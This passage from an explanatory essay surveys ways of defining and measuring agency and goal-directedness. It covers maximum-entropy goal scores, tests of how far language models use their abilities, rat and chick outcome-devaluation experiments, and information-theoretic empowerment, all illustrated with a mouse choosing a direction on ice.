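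The investigator first chooses which variable to treat as the decision and which goal to test. Many policies may achieve the goal equally often, so the investigator takes the most random one for each level of success. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the policy with the highest entropy avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how successful it is. The investigator then finds which of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour and checks how much better it does than a uniform guess. For a policy π and a utility function *U*,

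MEG(π, *U*) = max E[ log π*(*D*) − log(1/*n*) ],

where *D* is the decision, *n* is the number of options, π* ranges over the maximum entropy policies for *U*, and the average is over what the system actually does. If there are several decisions, their contributions add up.

When there is only one decision, the maximum entropy policies give each option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β measures how reliably the system picks the better option. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best. On the ice, going right has an expected utility of 0.70 and going left has 0.30, so the model mouse goes right with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4β)). Some value of β will match any real mouse, and the score in bits depends only on the probability *r* of going right:

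MEG = 1 + *r* log₂ *r* + (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*).

A mouse scores 1 bit if it always goes right, 0.53 bits if it goes right nine times in ten, and 0 if it goes right half the time. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms in their example, in which a mouse sees the cheese and moves towards it with probability 0.8. This mouse scores 0.19 (0.28 bits), and one that never errs scores 0.69 (1 bit).

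A mouse that always goes left also scores 1 bit, since a large negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because avoiding the cheese so consistently is unlikely to be an accident. They note that anyone who disagrees can give a negative sign to the scores of policies that do worse than chance.

The score also doesn't depend on how much is at stake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying all the utilities by a constant leaves it unchanged. This is reasonable because the units of utility are arbitrary, but it gives an odd result in the ice example. If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.501, always going right improves the mouse's chances by only a tenth of a percentage point over choosing at random, yet the mouse still scores a full bit. At exactly 0.5, its choice makes no difference to its chances and the score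 drops to zero.

The clockwork mouse also scores 1 bit, because MEG compares the goal with a random guess, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with the best mechanical descriptions. A high score is therefore evidence that the behaviour is not random, but not that a goal explains it better than a mechanism would. If the cheese is visible and equally likely to be on either side, the clockwork mouse scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, because it moves towards the cheese only half the time.

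### When nobody knows the goal

An investigator may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. In such cases, they take the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as every function of one chosen variable. For a variable with two values, like getting the cheese or not, there are effectively three functions to try, which correspond to wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it and being indifferent.

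The score depends heavily on the choice of variable. If the class includes utility functions over the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out. They conclude that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. The score may also be misleadingly low if the investigator overlooks the variable that the system actually pursues.

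They also prove that if a decision can affect an outcome only through some earlier variable, the system must score at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. On the ice, the mouse's choice affects the cheese it gets only through the square where it ends up. A mouse that always goes right scores 1 bit for the square and 1 bit for the cheese, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the mouse values the square or the cheese.

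MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated grid with four rows and ten columns. The agent must get from one corner to another without falling off the cliff between them, and wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. With one goal square, the best policy scored 37.8 in natural-log units for the true goal. The score fell to 21.4 with two goal squares and 16.8 with three, because success was easier and so gave less evidence of a goal. It rose slightly to 18.9 with four. When the experimenters treated the goal as unknown, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and its behaviour therefore fit the goal of reaching only those.

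In another experiment, policies departed from the best action with a fixed probability. For the true goal, a policy with probability 0.1 scored only 2.4, and one with probability 0.5 scored 0.2. The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is probably so steep because maximum entropy policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these policies made mistakes near the cliff as often as anywhere else. With the goal unknown, the policy with probability 0.1 scored 26.1. A low score for a particular goal may therefore mean that a system makes mistakes in a pattern that does not fit the model.

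The unknown-goal scores are only lower bounds, because the search for the best utility function can stop before finding it. With one goal square, the search reached an average score of 34.3, although the true goal scores 37.8.

### Lack of ability and lack of pursuit

A system can also do badly because it is unable to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate this from a failure to pursue the goal. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses its abilities towards a given goal, and they calculate it as

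GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its abilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. On the ice, a random mouse gets the cheese 50 per cent of the time and the best policy gets it 70 per cent of the time. A mouse that goes right nine times in ten gets it 66 per cent of the time, so its score is (0.66 − 0.50)/(0.70 − 0.50) = 0.8.

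| Mouse | MEG for cheese, in bits | GD for cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 1 | 1 |
| Goes right nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| Goes right half the time | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 1 | −1 |

These GD scores assume that the mouse can reliably turn whichever way it wants. If a separate experiment showed that it confuses left and right one time in ten, it could do no better than 66 per cent, and the second mouse would score 1. MEG does not adjust for this kind of error.

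The difficulty is finding out what the system can do. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that divide into smaller ones and tested each part separately. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy, with a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulated a builder who made errors of the same size as the model's in this test and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the simulated results as the ceiling.

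In a second task, the model received the block heights in advance and had to produce two towers of nearly equal height, which requires thinking through the possible arrangements. In another, it had to build these towers while the environment sometimes replaced its move with a random one or showed it an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined measuring, planning and building. Each task had 30 runs with three blocks, 30 with four and 30 with five.

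Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and three from Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results did not rule out that these two fully used their abilities on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them.

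The scores differed from plain performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on the measuring task, but its performance was still far below its ceiling.

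A long conversation might also explain the drop in performance, since language models often do worse as the text they have to track grows. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to combine the parts themselves, so length doesn't fully explain the drop, although it did hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance in some cases.

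The method depends on models performing as well as they can on the small tests. If a model underperformed on those tests as much as on the full task, the method would underestimate its ability and score it too high. Everitt and colleagues think short tasks demand less goal-directedness, which is plausible but hard to verify independently. They also measured only how well models pursued the goal in the instructions. Developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, and a model pursuing brevity would seem to neglect the blocks.

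The more important limitation for deciding what is an agent is that the measure takes the goal and the abilities as given. The clockwork mouse scores 1 because it does everything it can do, and this happens to be best for the goal. The measure is useful for comparing systems that people already regard as pursuing goals, but it does not show that those systems pursue goals.

### Useless keys and internal maps

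Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, added tests of internal states to behavioural tests. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigate to a goal square in simulated mazes. The model made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

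When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The experimenters then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistakes were moves towards the key. When a maze had two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. Reaching the goal square explains most of the model's moves, but an investigator who tested only that goal would have counted the remaining mistakes as noise, even though they are not random.

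Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered some of the model's upcoming moves and a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. This matters because a wrong move may come from a wrong belief. A mouse that always goes left might dislike cheese, or it might want cheese but be wrong about where the cheese is. On the ice, both mice have the same MEG and GD scores. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and others that behaviour reveals less about a system's goals the more the system's picture of the world differs from reality. A probe could in principle distinguish the two mice, although finding information inside a system does not prove that the system uses it.

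Other researchers also rely on behaviour but score several aspects of it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, describes the Functional Intentionality Test of Chiappetta and Mahari, who based their definition of intentionality on American case law and philosophical writing on intent. One part of the test scores purpose by checking whether a system keeps a stable goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it, with the lowest level for systems that merely react. Stability is a debatable criterion, since a person who drops a plan when asked to is no less an agent. Orseau and colleagues also had to allow changes of goal to get a sensible result for one of their triangles.

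### Whether behaviour is enough

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue that no account based on outward behaviour alone can identify agents. They say that inferring agency only from behaviour makes behaviour the definition of agency, so a system that merely imitates an agent will count as one. Systems that behave alike can also work very differently inside, and circumstances can hide an ability, as when the best poker player at the table loses because of bad cards.

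They propose a necessary condition that concerns how a system transforms its inputs, and they distinguish three classes. A Class I system has no memory and passes its input on, perhaps amplified, as a simple reflex does. A Class II system has memory, but the rule by which it transforms inputs never changes. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes in response to the system's earlier outputs:

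*R*(*t*) = *T*ₜ[*I*(*t*)] + noise, and *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*(*t*)),

where *I* is the input, *R* the output, *T* the rule and *G* the way in which the rule changes. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. The clockwork mouse fails this condition. So does AlphaGo's policy network once its training is over, although it is one of the clearest agents for Orseau and colleagues.

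Kagan and colleagues illustrate the classes with simulations of a thermostat, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has previously received) and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. The thermostat is a poor illustration because the simulated one switches on and off on a fixed schedule regardless of its input, like a timer. They also put on/off thermostats in Class I but list "bang-bang" thermostats, another name for the same thing, in Class II.

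A behaviourist can reasonably reply to the poker example that what the player would have done with better cards is still behaviour, even though nobody observed it. On this view, the example shows that a short record is inadequate, and the remedy is to deal more hands. The tests that Kagan and colleagues use support this reply. To find out whether a component has memory or adapts, they vary its input and check whether the relation between input and output depends on the past or drifts over time, which does not require opening the component.

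The difference between Class II and Class III also depends on how the system is described. Suppose a mouse goes to whichever side has had the cheese more often so far. If the cheese moves from the right to the left, one investigator may say the mouse's rule has changed from "go right" to "go left", which puts it in Class III. Another may say its rule was always "go to the side with the higher count" and only the count has changed, which puts it in Class II. The equations allow both readings because *G* is a fixed rule and *T* can be treated as part of the system's memory.

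The two sides still disagree about some cases. One is a machine that looks up every response in an enormous table and would match a real mouse in every possible situation. Kagan and colleagues would deny that it is an agent if its rule never changes, while a follower of Dennett would call it one because ascribing goals to it predicts everything it does. The clockwork mouse is an easier case because it produces the same record as a mouse that has learned to go right only while the cheese is usually on the right. A behaviourist can tell them apart by moving the cheese to the left, giving both mice time to learn, and watching which one changes direction.

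## Animal experiments that change what an action brings about

Animal psychologists have relied for decades on interventions like moving the cheese to see which mouse changes direction. They train an animal to do something that earns a reward, then change either what the action brings about or how much the animal values the result, and check whether the animal still acts the same way. Kenton and colleagues later based a formal definition of agents on a similar idea.

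Watching animals in their natural surroundings does not show whether they act to achieve goals, because evolution has fitted most of their behaviour to those surroundings. A chick that walks towards food usually gets to eat. It may know that walking brings it closer to the food, or it may walk towards anything that looks like food. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart only by putting the chick somewhere unnatural, where walking towards food does not get it the food.

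### Belief and desire as testable conditions

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set two conditions for explaining an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. The action must depend on an instrumental belief, meaning knowledge that the action produces a certain outcome, and on a desire for that outcome. If a rat presses a lever because it believes that pressing produces food and it wants the food, it should press less when either the belief or the desire weakens. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) states the conditions without mentioning mental states. It defines an action as goal-directed if the action is demonstrably sensitive both to changes in its causal relation to its consequences and to changes in their value.

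Heyes and Dickinson (1995) argue in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that nobody can credibly treat beliefs and desires as real states of animals until someone specifies when explaining behaviour by them is unacceptable. Such limits are needed because people are tempted to explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light by what the sunflower wants.

### Making the food undesirable

The classic test of desire comes from Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and also received another food whether or not they pressed. Adams and Dickinson then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food, by letting them eat it and then making them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. When the rats could press the lever again, those averse to the earned food pressed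 less than the others. Illness alone cannot explain this difference, since both groups had been ill and had lost their taste for a food.

Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. During the final test, pressing the lever produces no food. If it did, even a rat that started the test with no idea what pressing produced could get the unpleasant food, learn that pressing has bad results, and press less. Without food, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant. All the rats gradually press less when they get nothing for it, so the evidence is the difference in pressing between the groups.

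The result rules out the theory that a reward only strengthens a connection between a situation and a response. On that theory, the rats should have pressed the lever as much as before, because they had not pressed it since the food became unpleasant and so nothing had weakened the connection.

A variant with two actions rules out a general loss of appetite or energy. A rat learns to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then eats as much as it wants of one food. In the test, it performs less of the action that used to produce that food.

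### Breaking the link between action and outcome

To test the belief, the experimenter leaves the food as attractive as ever and makes the action pointless. This is contingency degradation. Psychologists commonly measure how far an outcome *O* depends on an action *A* by the difference

Δ*P* = P(*O* | *A*) − P(*O* | no *A*).

Suppose a rat gets a pellet with probability 0.05 in each second in which it presses the lever, and never otherwise, so Δ*P* is 0.05. The experimenter then starts delivering pellets with the same probability in each second in which the rat does not press. Food follows pressing as often as before, but Δ*P* is now zero because the rat would get as many pellets if it did nothing. Rats respond to this change by pressing less, according to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review of how the brain selects actions.

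If food only strengthened whatever the rat had just done, pressing should continue, since food still follows it as often. However, free pellets also take time to eat, which leaves less time for pressing. An experimenter can check whether this explains a drop in pressing by training two actions that earn different foods and then giving away only one of the foods. Time spent eating would reduce both actions, whereas a rat that knows what each action produces should mainly give up the one whose food is now free.

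### Food that moves away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, reversed the link between action and outcome instead of removing it. Forty hungry chicks, a few days old, learned to eat from a cup and then had to reach it along a straight runway. Photocells tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If a chick 10 centimetres from the cup took a 2-centimetre step towards it, the distance grew to 12 centimetres, so the chick could reach the cup only by walking away from it. For the other half, the cup moved half as far as the chick. The same step reduced the distance to 9 centimetres, so these chicks only had to walk further than usual.

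Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute per trial to reach the food.

| What moved with the chick | Success when it moved twice as far | Success when it moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup | 35% | 99% |
| The cup and everything else the chick could see | 22% | 94% |

The chicks in the middle column mostly drove the cup away by chasing it. The other chicks coped with a moving cup, so its strangeness doesn't explain the failure. On the last day, Hershberger turned the motor off and all four groups reached the cup in at least 96 per cent of trials, so the chicks that had failed weren't too weak or too little hungry. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that a chick's approach to food does not depend on a belief that approaching will get it the food.

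Hershberger, however, was testing William Powers's theory that animals act by negative feedback, continually reducing the difference between what they perceive and what they intend to perceive. On this theory, the chick does have the goal of making the cup look larger, but its legs respond automatically when the cup looks too small. When the effect of walking is reversed, the same response drives the cup away. A thermostat wired to a cooler instead of a heater would fail the belief criterion in the same way, because it would keep the cooler running as the room got colder.

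The chicks also show that interpreting behaviour just by watching it can mislead. Some of those whose cup moved alone strolled away from it, pecking at the wall with what Hershberger called "pretended interest", then suddenly turned and lunged. The lunges drove the cup away, and every chick in that group got worse at reaching the food after an initial improvement, even though the behaviour looked cunning.

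### The same changes on the ice

All three kinds of intervention can be applied to the mouse on the ice. The table gives the probability of getting cheese after each choice and what a mouse that wants cheese should do once it learns about the change.

| What the experimenter does | Going right | Going left | Mouse that wants cheese | Clockwork mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right | Right |
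| Hands out cheese regardless of direction | 0.70 | 0.70 | Either | Right |
| Makes the mouse slip three times in four | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left | Right |
| Makes cheese unpleasant | 0.70 | 0.30 | Left | Right |

Giving the mouse cheese whichever way it goes is the least informative change here, because a mouse that knows its choice no longer matters has no reason to stop going right. The procedure works better with a rat pressing a lever, because pressing takes effort and the rat gains something by stopping. Making the mouse slip three times in four corresponds to Hershberger's runway, since the mouse must set off left to have a good chance of reaching the right-hand square. The clockwork mouse fails every test that requires it to change its behavior.

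### When an action becomes a habit

A rat that passes the devaluation test may fail it after more practice, continuing to press the lever even though it would refuse the food if offered it. Psychologists then call the response a habit, meaning that the situation triggers it without any thought of the outcome. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit when a rat is free to press throughout a long session.

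Whether an action becomes a habit depends on how predictable the reward is, as well as on the amount of practice. In another procedure that Bouton describes, rats could earn food only during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less when the food became unpleasant. Pressing became a habit if every tone brought at least one pellet, but it stayed goal-directed if only half the tones did, even with the same number of rewarded presses. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward is certain.

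Habits can also revert to goal-directed action. In one of Bouton's experiments, rats that had practised enough to form a habit spent a single session earning a different food from usual, and their pressing became sensitive to devaluation again. Eating an unrelated food for half an hour just before the test had the same effect. In another experiment, rats learned to press in one box and then practised in a second box until pressing there was a habit. After the experimenters made the food unpleasant in both boxes, the rats cut back on pressing in the first box but went on pressing in the second.

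### Habits in people

Researchers have found it much harder to produce habits in people through more practice. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential study by Tricomi and colleagues in which participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, while people who had trained for three days did not. Three later studies failed to reproduce this difference. One was *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit and colleagues, 2018), in which none of the five experiments produced stronger habits through longer training, although participants did continue to make some responses for outcomes that had lost their value.

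Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many people who seemed to have habits still wanted the snack. A person who is full may press a key to earn food for later, or to do well in the experiment. The researchers therefore used money instead of food, and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money. Of the 107 participants in the main analysis, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Longer training again made no detectable difference, though the study could have missed a small effect. Most participants stopped responding for the outcome that now cost them money, and those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed data from two of the earlier studies and found that devaluation tended to have worked less well for people who showed apparent habits.

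Contingency degradation has not solved the problem. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports no sign of habits after three days of training and concludes that the test was probably not sensitive enough. This explanation requires independent evidence that the participants had formed a habit. Otherwise a researcher could explain away any failure to find a habit by saying that the test had missed it.

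Response times provide some such evidence. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people who had practised one set of responses more than another were biased towards the more familiar set when they answered within about half a second to a second. The bias largely disappeared when they took two and a half to three seconds. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) introduced a different task and reports that longer training on it also produces habits. It attributes earlier failures to produce habits this way partly to short, concentrated training in an unfamiliar laboratory.

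### A verdict on a response, not on an animal

These results make it hard to say that a rat as a whole passes or fails. It is easier to judge a particular response, made in particular circumstances after a particular amount of training. Bouton's rats pressed out of habit in one box and to get the food in another, despite the same training history and aversion in both. A person may likewise act from habit when hurried and deliberately when not.

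Hershberger's most successful chick, No. 3, reached the cup in 54 of its last 60 trials, even though it was in the group whose whole surroundings moved twice as far as they did. It faced the wall and stepped sideways until a piece of shiny tape above the cup was directly in front of it, and only then lowered its head to eat. If it looked down too early, it chased the cup away like the others. Its ordinary approach to food failed the test to the end. The sidestepping, which the chick had learned because it led to food, looks much more like goal-directed action, although Hershberger did not test whether it depended on the chick's hunger.

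One could still call an animal an agent if at least one of its responses passes the test. This seems reasonable for rats and people, since a rat that presses a lever out of habit gives no reason to doubt that rats have goals. But it makes it hard to show that an animal is not an agent, because an experimenter would have to test everything the animal can do.

### Slow learning and failed manipulations

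An animal may also fail because it has not had enough time to learn. Hershberger's chicks had a hundred trials each and very little earlier experience of walking. He acknowledges that a system able to reorganize itself could in principle have corrected for the reversal eventually, though he saw no sign of this. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff raised a related objection to Heyes and Dickinson, that a chick that chases the cup still gets food on around 30 per cent of trials, which may be enough to sustain its belief that approaching works.

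Heyes and Dickinson reply with the example of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small light because it signalled food. They then made pecking cancel the food. The pigeon pecked, got nothing and eventually stopped. Once it had stopped, food followed the light again, which made the pigeon resume pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Since the pigeon had experienced the benefit of not pecking, a lack of relevant experience cannot explain its behaviour.

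This is a good reply for the pigeon, but it does not show that the chicks would never have learned. *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks* (Woodruff and Starr, 1978) provides better evidence about chicks. Woodruff and Starr force-fed chicks from hatching so that the chicks could never get food by approaching it. The chicks still approached a lit key that signalled food and made feeding movements at it, so chicks can approach food signals without having learned that approaching gets them food. Any test that depends on adaptation, including the causal definition, still has the problem of how long to wait before declaring a failure.

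Other failures occur because the experimenter changed the wrong thing. Rats that learn to press for sugar solution when hungry do not immediately press less when they are thirsty instead. Their pressing does change if they have previously consumed sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty, because they have to discover what each is worth to them in that state. Heyes and Dickinson point out that one might wrongly conclude from the first result that the rats have no goal. Similarly, *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that rats that were less hungry than before pressed less for food pellets only if they had already eaten the pellets in that state, and that the effect of this experience depended on how much training they had received. The human studies with snacks may have gone wrong in a similar way.

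Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single experiment is decisive, because researchers can always blame a failure on a background assumption. But they defend their criteria as useful in practice and argue that researchers can be too cautious about negative results. If researchers excuse every failure, they can no longer test the hypothesis that animals have beliefs and desires.

Allen and Bekoff also argued that a response could reveal a mental state without being a rational means to anything. For example, a bee may have a map of its surroundings even if its behaviour does not satisfy the two criteria. Heyes and Dickinson allowed that such states may exist, but asked how anyone could tell them apart from states that do not represent anything. A response that fails the tests may therefore still have a mental cause that they cannot detect.

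### Associations that could pass the test

A rat might also pass the devaluation test without believing that pressing produces food. Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2016), in *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, built a computer model of the relevant brain areas. In the model, the representation of a lever activates the representation of its associated food, whose current value depends on the animal's state. When the rat is full, the lever becomes less attractive, so pressing falls after devaluation even if the rat doesn't know what pressing does. The model can also account for the variant with a lever and a chain, because each object has its own food.

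An experimenter can rule out this explanation by using a single lever that the rat pushes left for one food and right for another. The sight of the lever then brings both foods to mind, so it cannot by itself favour either direction. The mouse on the ice is a similar case, since it makes both of its choices from the same square.

The association might instead run from the outcome to the response, so that thinking of a food triggers the movement that usually goes with it. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* describes theories with such a link, though one of them, the associative-cybernetic model, adds a link from the response to its outcome. Contingency degradation counts against a purely backward link. Free pellets should keep reminding the rat of food and so make it press more, but it presses less. An associative mechanism that passes one criterion may therefore fail the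 other, which is a good reason to require both.

More elaborate associative theories may explain both results. Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* describes a standard distinction between mere responses, which associations explain, and purposive actions, which must be explained by reasons. He argues that neither model fits every case and that there are at least two kinds of purposive action. Anyone who defines goal-directed action by its sensitivity to causes and values can easily accept an associative explanation, because an association that produces the right sensitivity is then one way of being goal-directed. Such an explanation is harder to accept for Heyes and Dickinson, who wanted evidence of belief and desire and would have to count a rat that passed both tests without representing that pressing causes food as a false positive.

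## Measuring how far actions change the surroundings

Psychologists use Δ*P* to measure how much difference an action makes to an outcome. On the ice, choosing right instead of left raises the mouse's chance of reaching the right-hand square from 0.25 to 0.75, so Δ*P* is 0.5. Perhaps the simplest causal account of agency is that an agent is anything that makes such a difference to its surroundings. In a post on agency in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list influence as one of eight dimensions of agency, since an agent's behaviour must have consequences to be relevant. But Δ*P* covers only one action and one outcome. To compare a mouse with a bacterium or a robot, researchers need a measure that works for any number of actions without having to choose an outcome.

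### Actions as a signal

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, took such a measure from the theory of communication. Engineers describe a telephone line by how the signal received depends on the signal sent. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as the signal sent and its later sensor readings as the signal received, with the world as the line between them. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information that the actions can transmit to the later readings:

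Empowerment = max I(*A*; *S*), where I(*A*; *S*) = Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s* | *a*) log₂ [*p*(*s* | *a*) / *p*(*s*)].

*A* is a sequence of actions, *S* is the sensor reading that follows it, and the maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities *p*(*a*) to the sequences. I(*A*; *S*) is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the reading. Because of the maximum, empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it usually does. If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings the agent can bring about, so an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has zero empowerment.

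The investigator has to set the actions from outside, because a record of past behaviour can mislead. Suppose the ice tilts left or right at random, so steeply that the mouse always slides downhill. If the mouse feels the tilt and sets off downhill, its direction predicts its final square perfectly, and the mutual information in the record is 1 bit. But the mouse would end up on the same square whichever way it set off. If an experimenter chose the direction by tossing a coin, the direction would no longer predict the square, and the capacity would be zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of later work, accept ordinary data only if the investigator can rule out common causes and any influence of the reading on the action.

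Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a general-purpose goal that might guide animals or robots when they have nothing more specific to do, not as a test for agents. They summarized this goal as keeping one's options open. They assumed that someone had already identified the agent's sensors and the parts it acts with.

In one of the original experiments in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues placed a simulated agent on an endless grid, where it could move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. The agent could sense its own position. It could reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment was log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, wherever it started. The researchers then added a box. When the box was immovable, it blocked some routes, and empowerment nearby fell to as little as 5.86 bits. When the agent could push the box and sense its position, empowerment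 near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could produce about 220 different combinations of its own position and the box's. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent moved the box just as much as before, because empowerment counts only the effects an agent can sense.

### The mouse's 0.19 bits

The mouse on the ice has two actions and can see which of two squares it ends up in. Whichever direction it chooses, the chance of slipping leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the square. If nobody knows the choice, the uncertainty is greatest, at 1 bit, when the mouse chooses each direction half the time. The capacity is the difference:

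1 − (−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

If the mouse slips three times in four, 0.75 and 0.25 swap places, and a mouse that wants the cheese should now go left. Δ*P* changes from 0.5 to −0.5, but the capacity is still 0.19 bits because it doesn't depend on the direction of the effect. If the mouse slips half the time, its choice makes no difference and the capacity is zero.

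The calculation doesn't include the cheese, so the score stays the same if the experimenter moves the cheese, removes it or makes it unpleasant. An investigator could include the cheese by recording only whether the mouse got it, which would give a capacity of 0.12 bits. But this figure would be the same if the cheese were usually on the left, and it would not show whether the mouse liked cheese.

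The mouse's empowerment also depends on what it knows. Suppose it slips one time in four on half the days and three times in four on the others. If it can tell which kind of day it is, its average empowerment is 0.19 bits. If it can't, each choice leads to each square half the time, and its empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues report more generally that the average empowerment of an agent that can recognize its situation is never lower than the empowerment of one that can't.

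For the clockwork mouse, the result depends on what counts as an action. If turning right is its only action, its empowerment is zero. But an investigator might say that its wheels could turn either way and that the spring is their controller. The mouse's empowerment is then 0.19 bits, because the calculation ignores how the controller behaves.

### Having influence and directing it

Now suppose that before each trial a mouse wants to reach either the left-hand or the right-hand square, with equal odds. The table compares four combinations of mouse and ice. The third column shows how many bits of information the mouse's final position gives about which square it wanted.

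| Mouse and ice | Empowerment | Information about the goal | Reaches the square it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for its goal, slips one time in four | 0.19 | 0.19 | 75% |
| Heads for its goal, slips three times in four | 0.19 | 0.19 | 25% |
| Heads away from its goal, slips three times in four | 0.19 | 0.19 | 75% |
| Always goes right, slips one time in four | 0.19 | 0 | 50% |

All four mice have the same ability to influence their surroundings. The last one doesn't use it to pursue its goals, and the second uses it in a way that defeats its own goals. Kenton and colleagues distinguish incidental influence from directed influence, which they attribute only to systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects.

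*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves how these quantities are related. An agent's goal can affect the outcome only through its actions, so the outcome cannot reveal more about the goal than the actions can transmit. But if an agent has one of several incompatible goals and would usually achieve whichever it had, the outcome must reveal a good deal about the goal. Reliable success therefore requires a minimum amount of influence. On this ice, 0.19 bits is just enough for the mouse to reach the square it wants 75 per cent of the time, and it would need 1 bit to reach it every time.

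The reverse does not hold, as their example of a person with a robot assistant shows. The person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. Under one of the robot's policies, the person can flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals, and has 9 bits of empowerment but no chance of achieving a goal. Under another, the switches are frozen and the person can achieve any of the four goals, but has only 3.70 bits of empowerment. A robot that tried to maximize the person's empowerment would choose the first policy.

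Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that rewiring an interface so that every goal leads to the wrong result leaves the information about the goal unchanged. This is what happens to the second mouse in the table if it keeps its old rule when the ice changes. They add that a person who reliably pursues a goal does not generate the most information. To use its full 0.19 bits, the mouse would have to choose at random, and it would then get the cheese only half the time. Always going right is the best policy for getting the cheese, but it transmits no information.

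### A random switch and a confined rat

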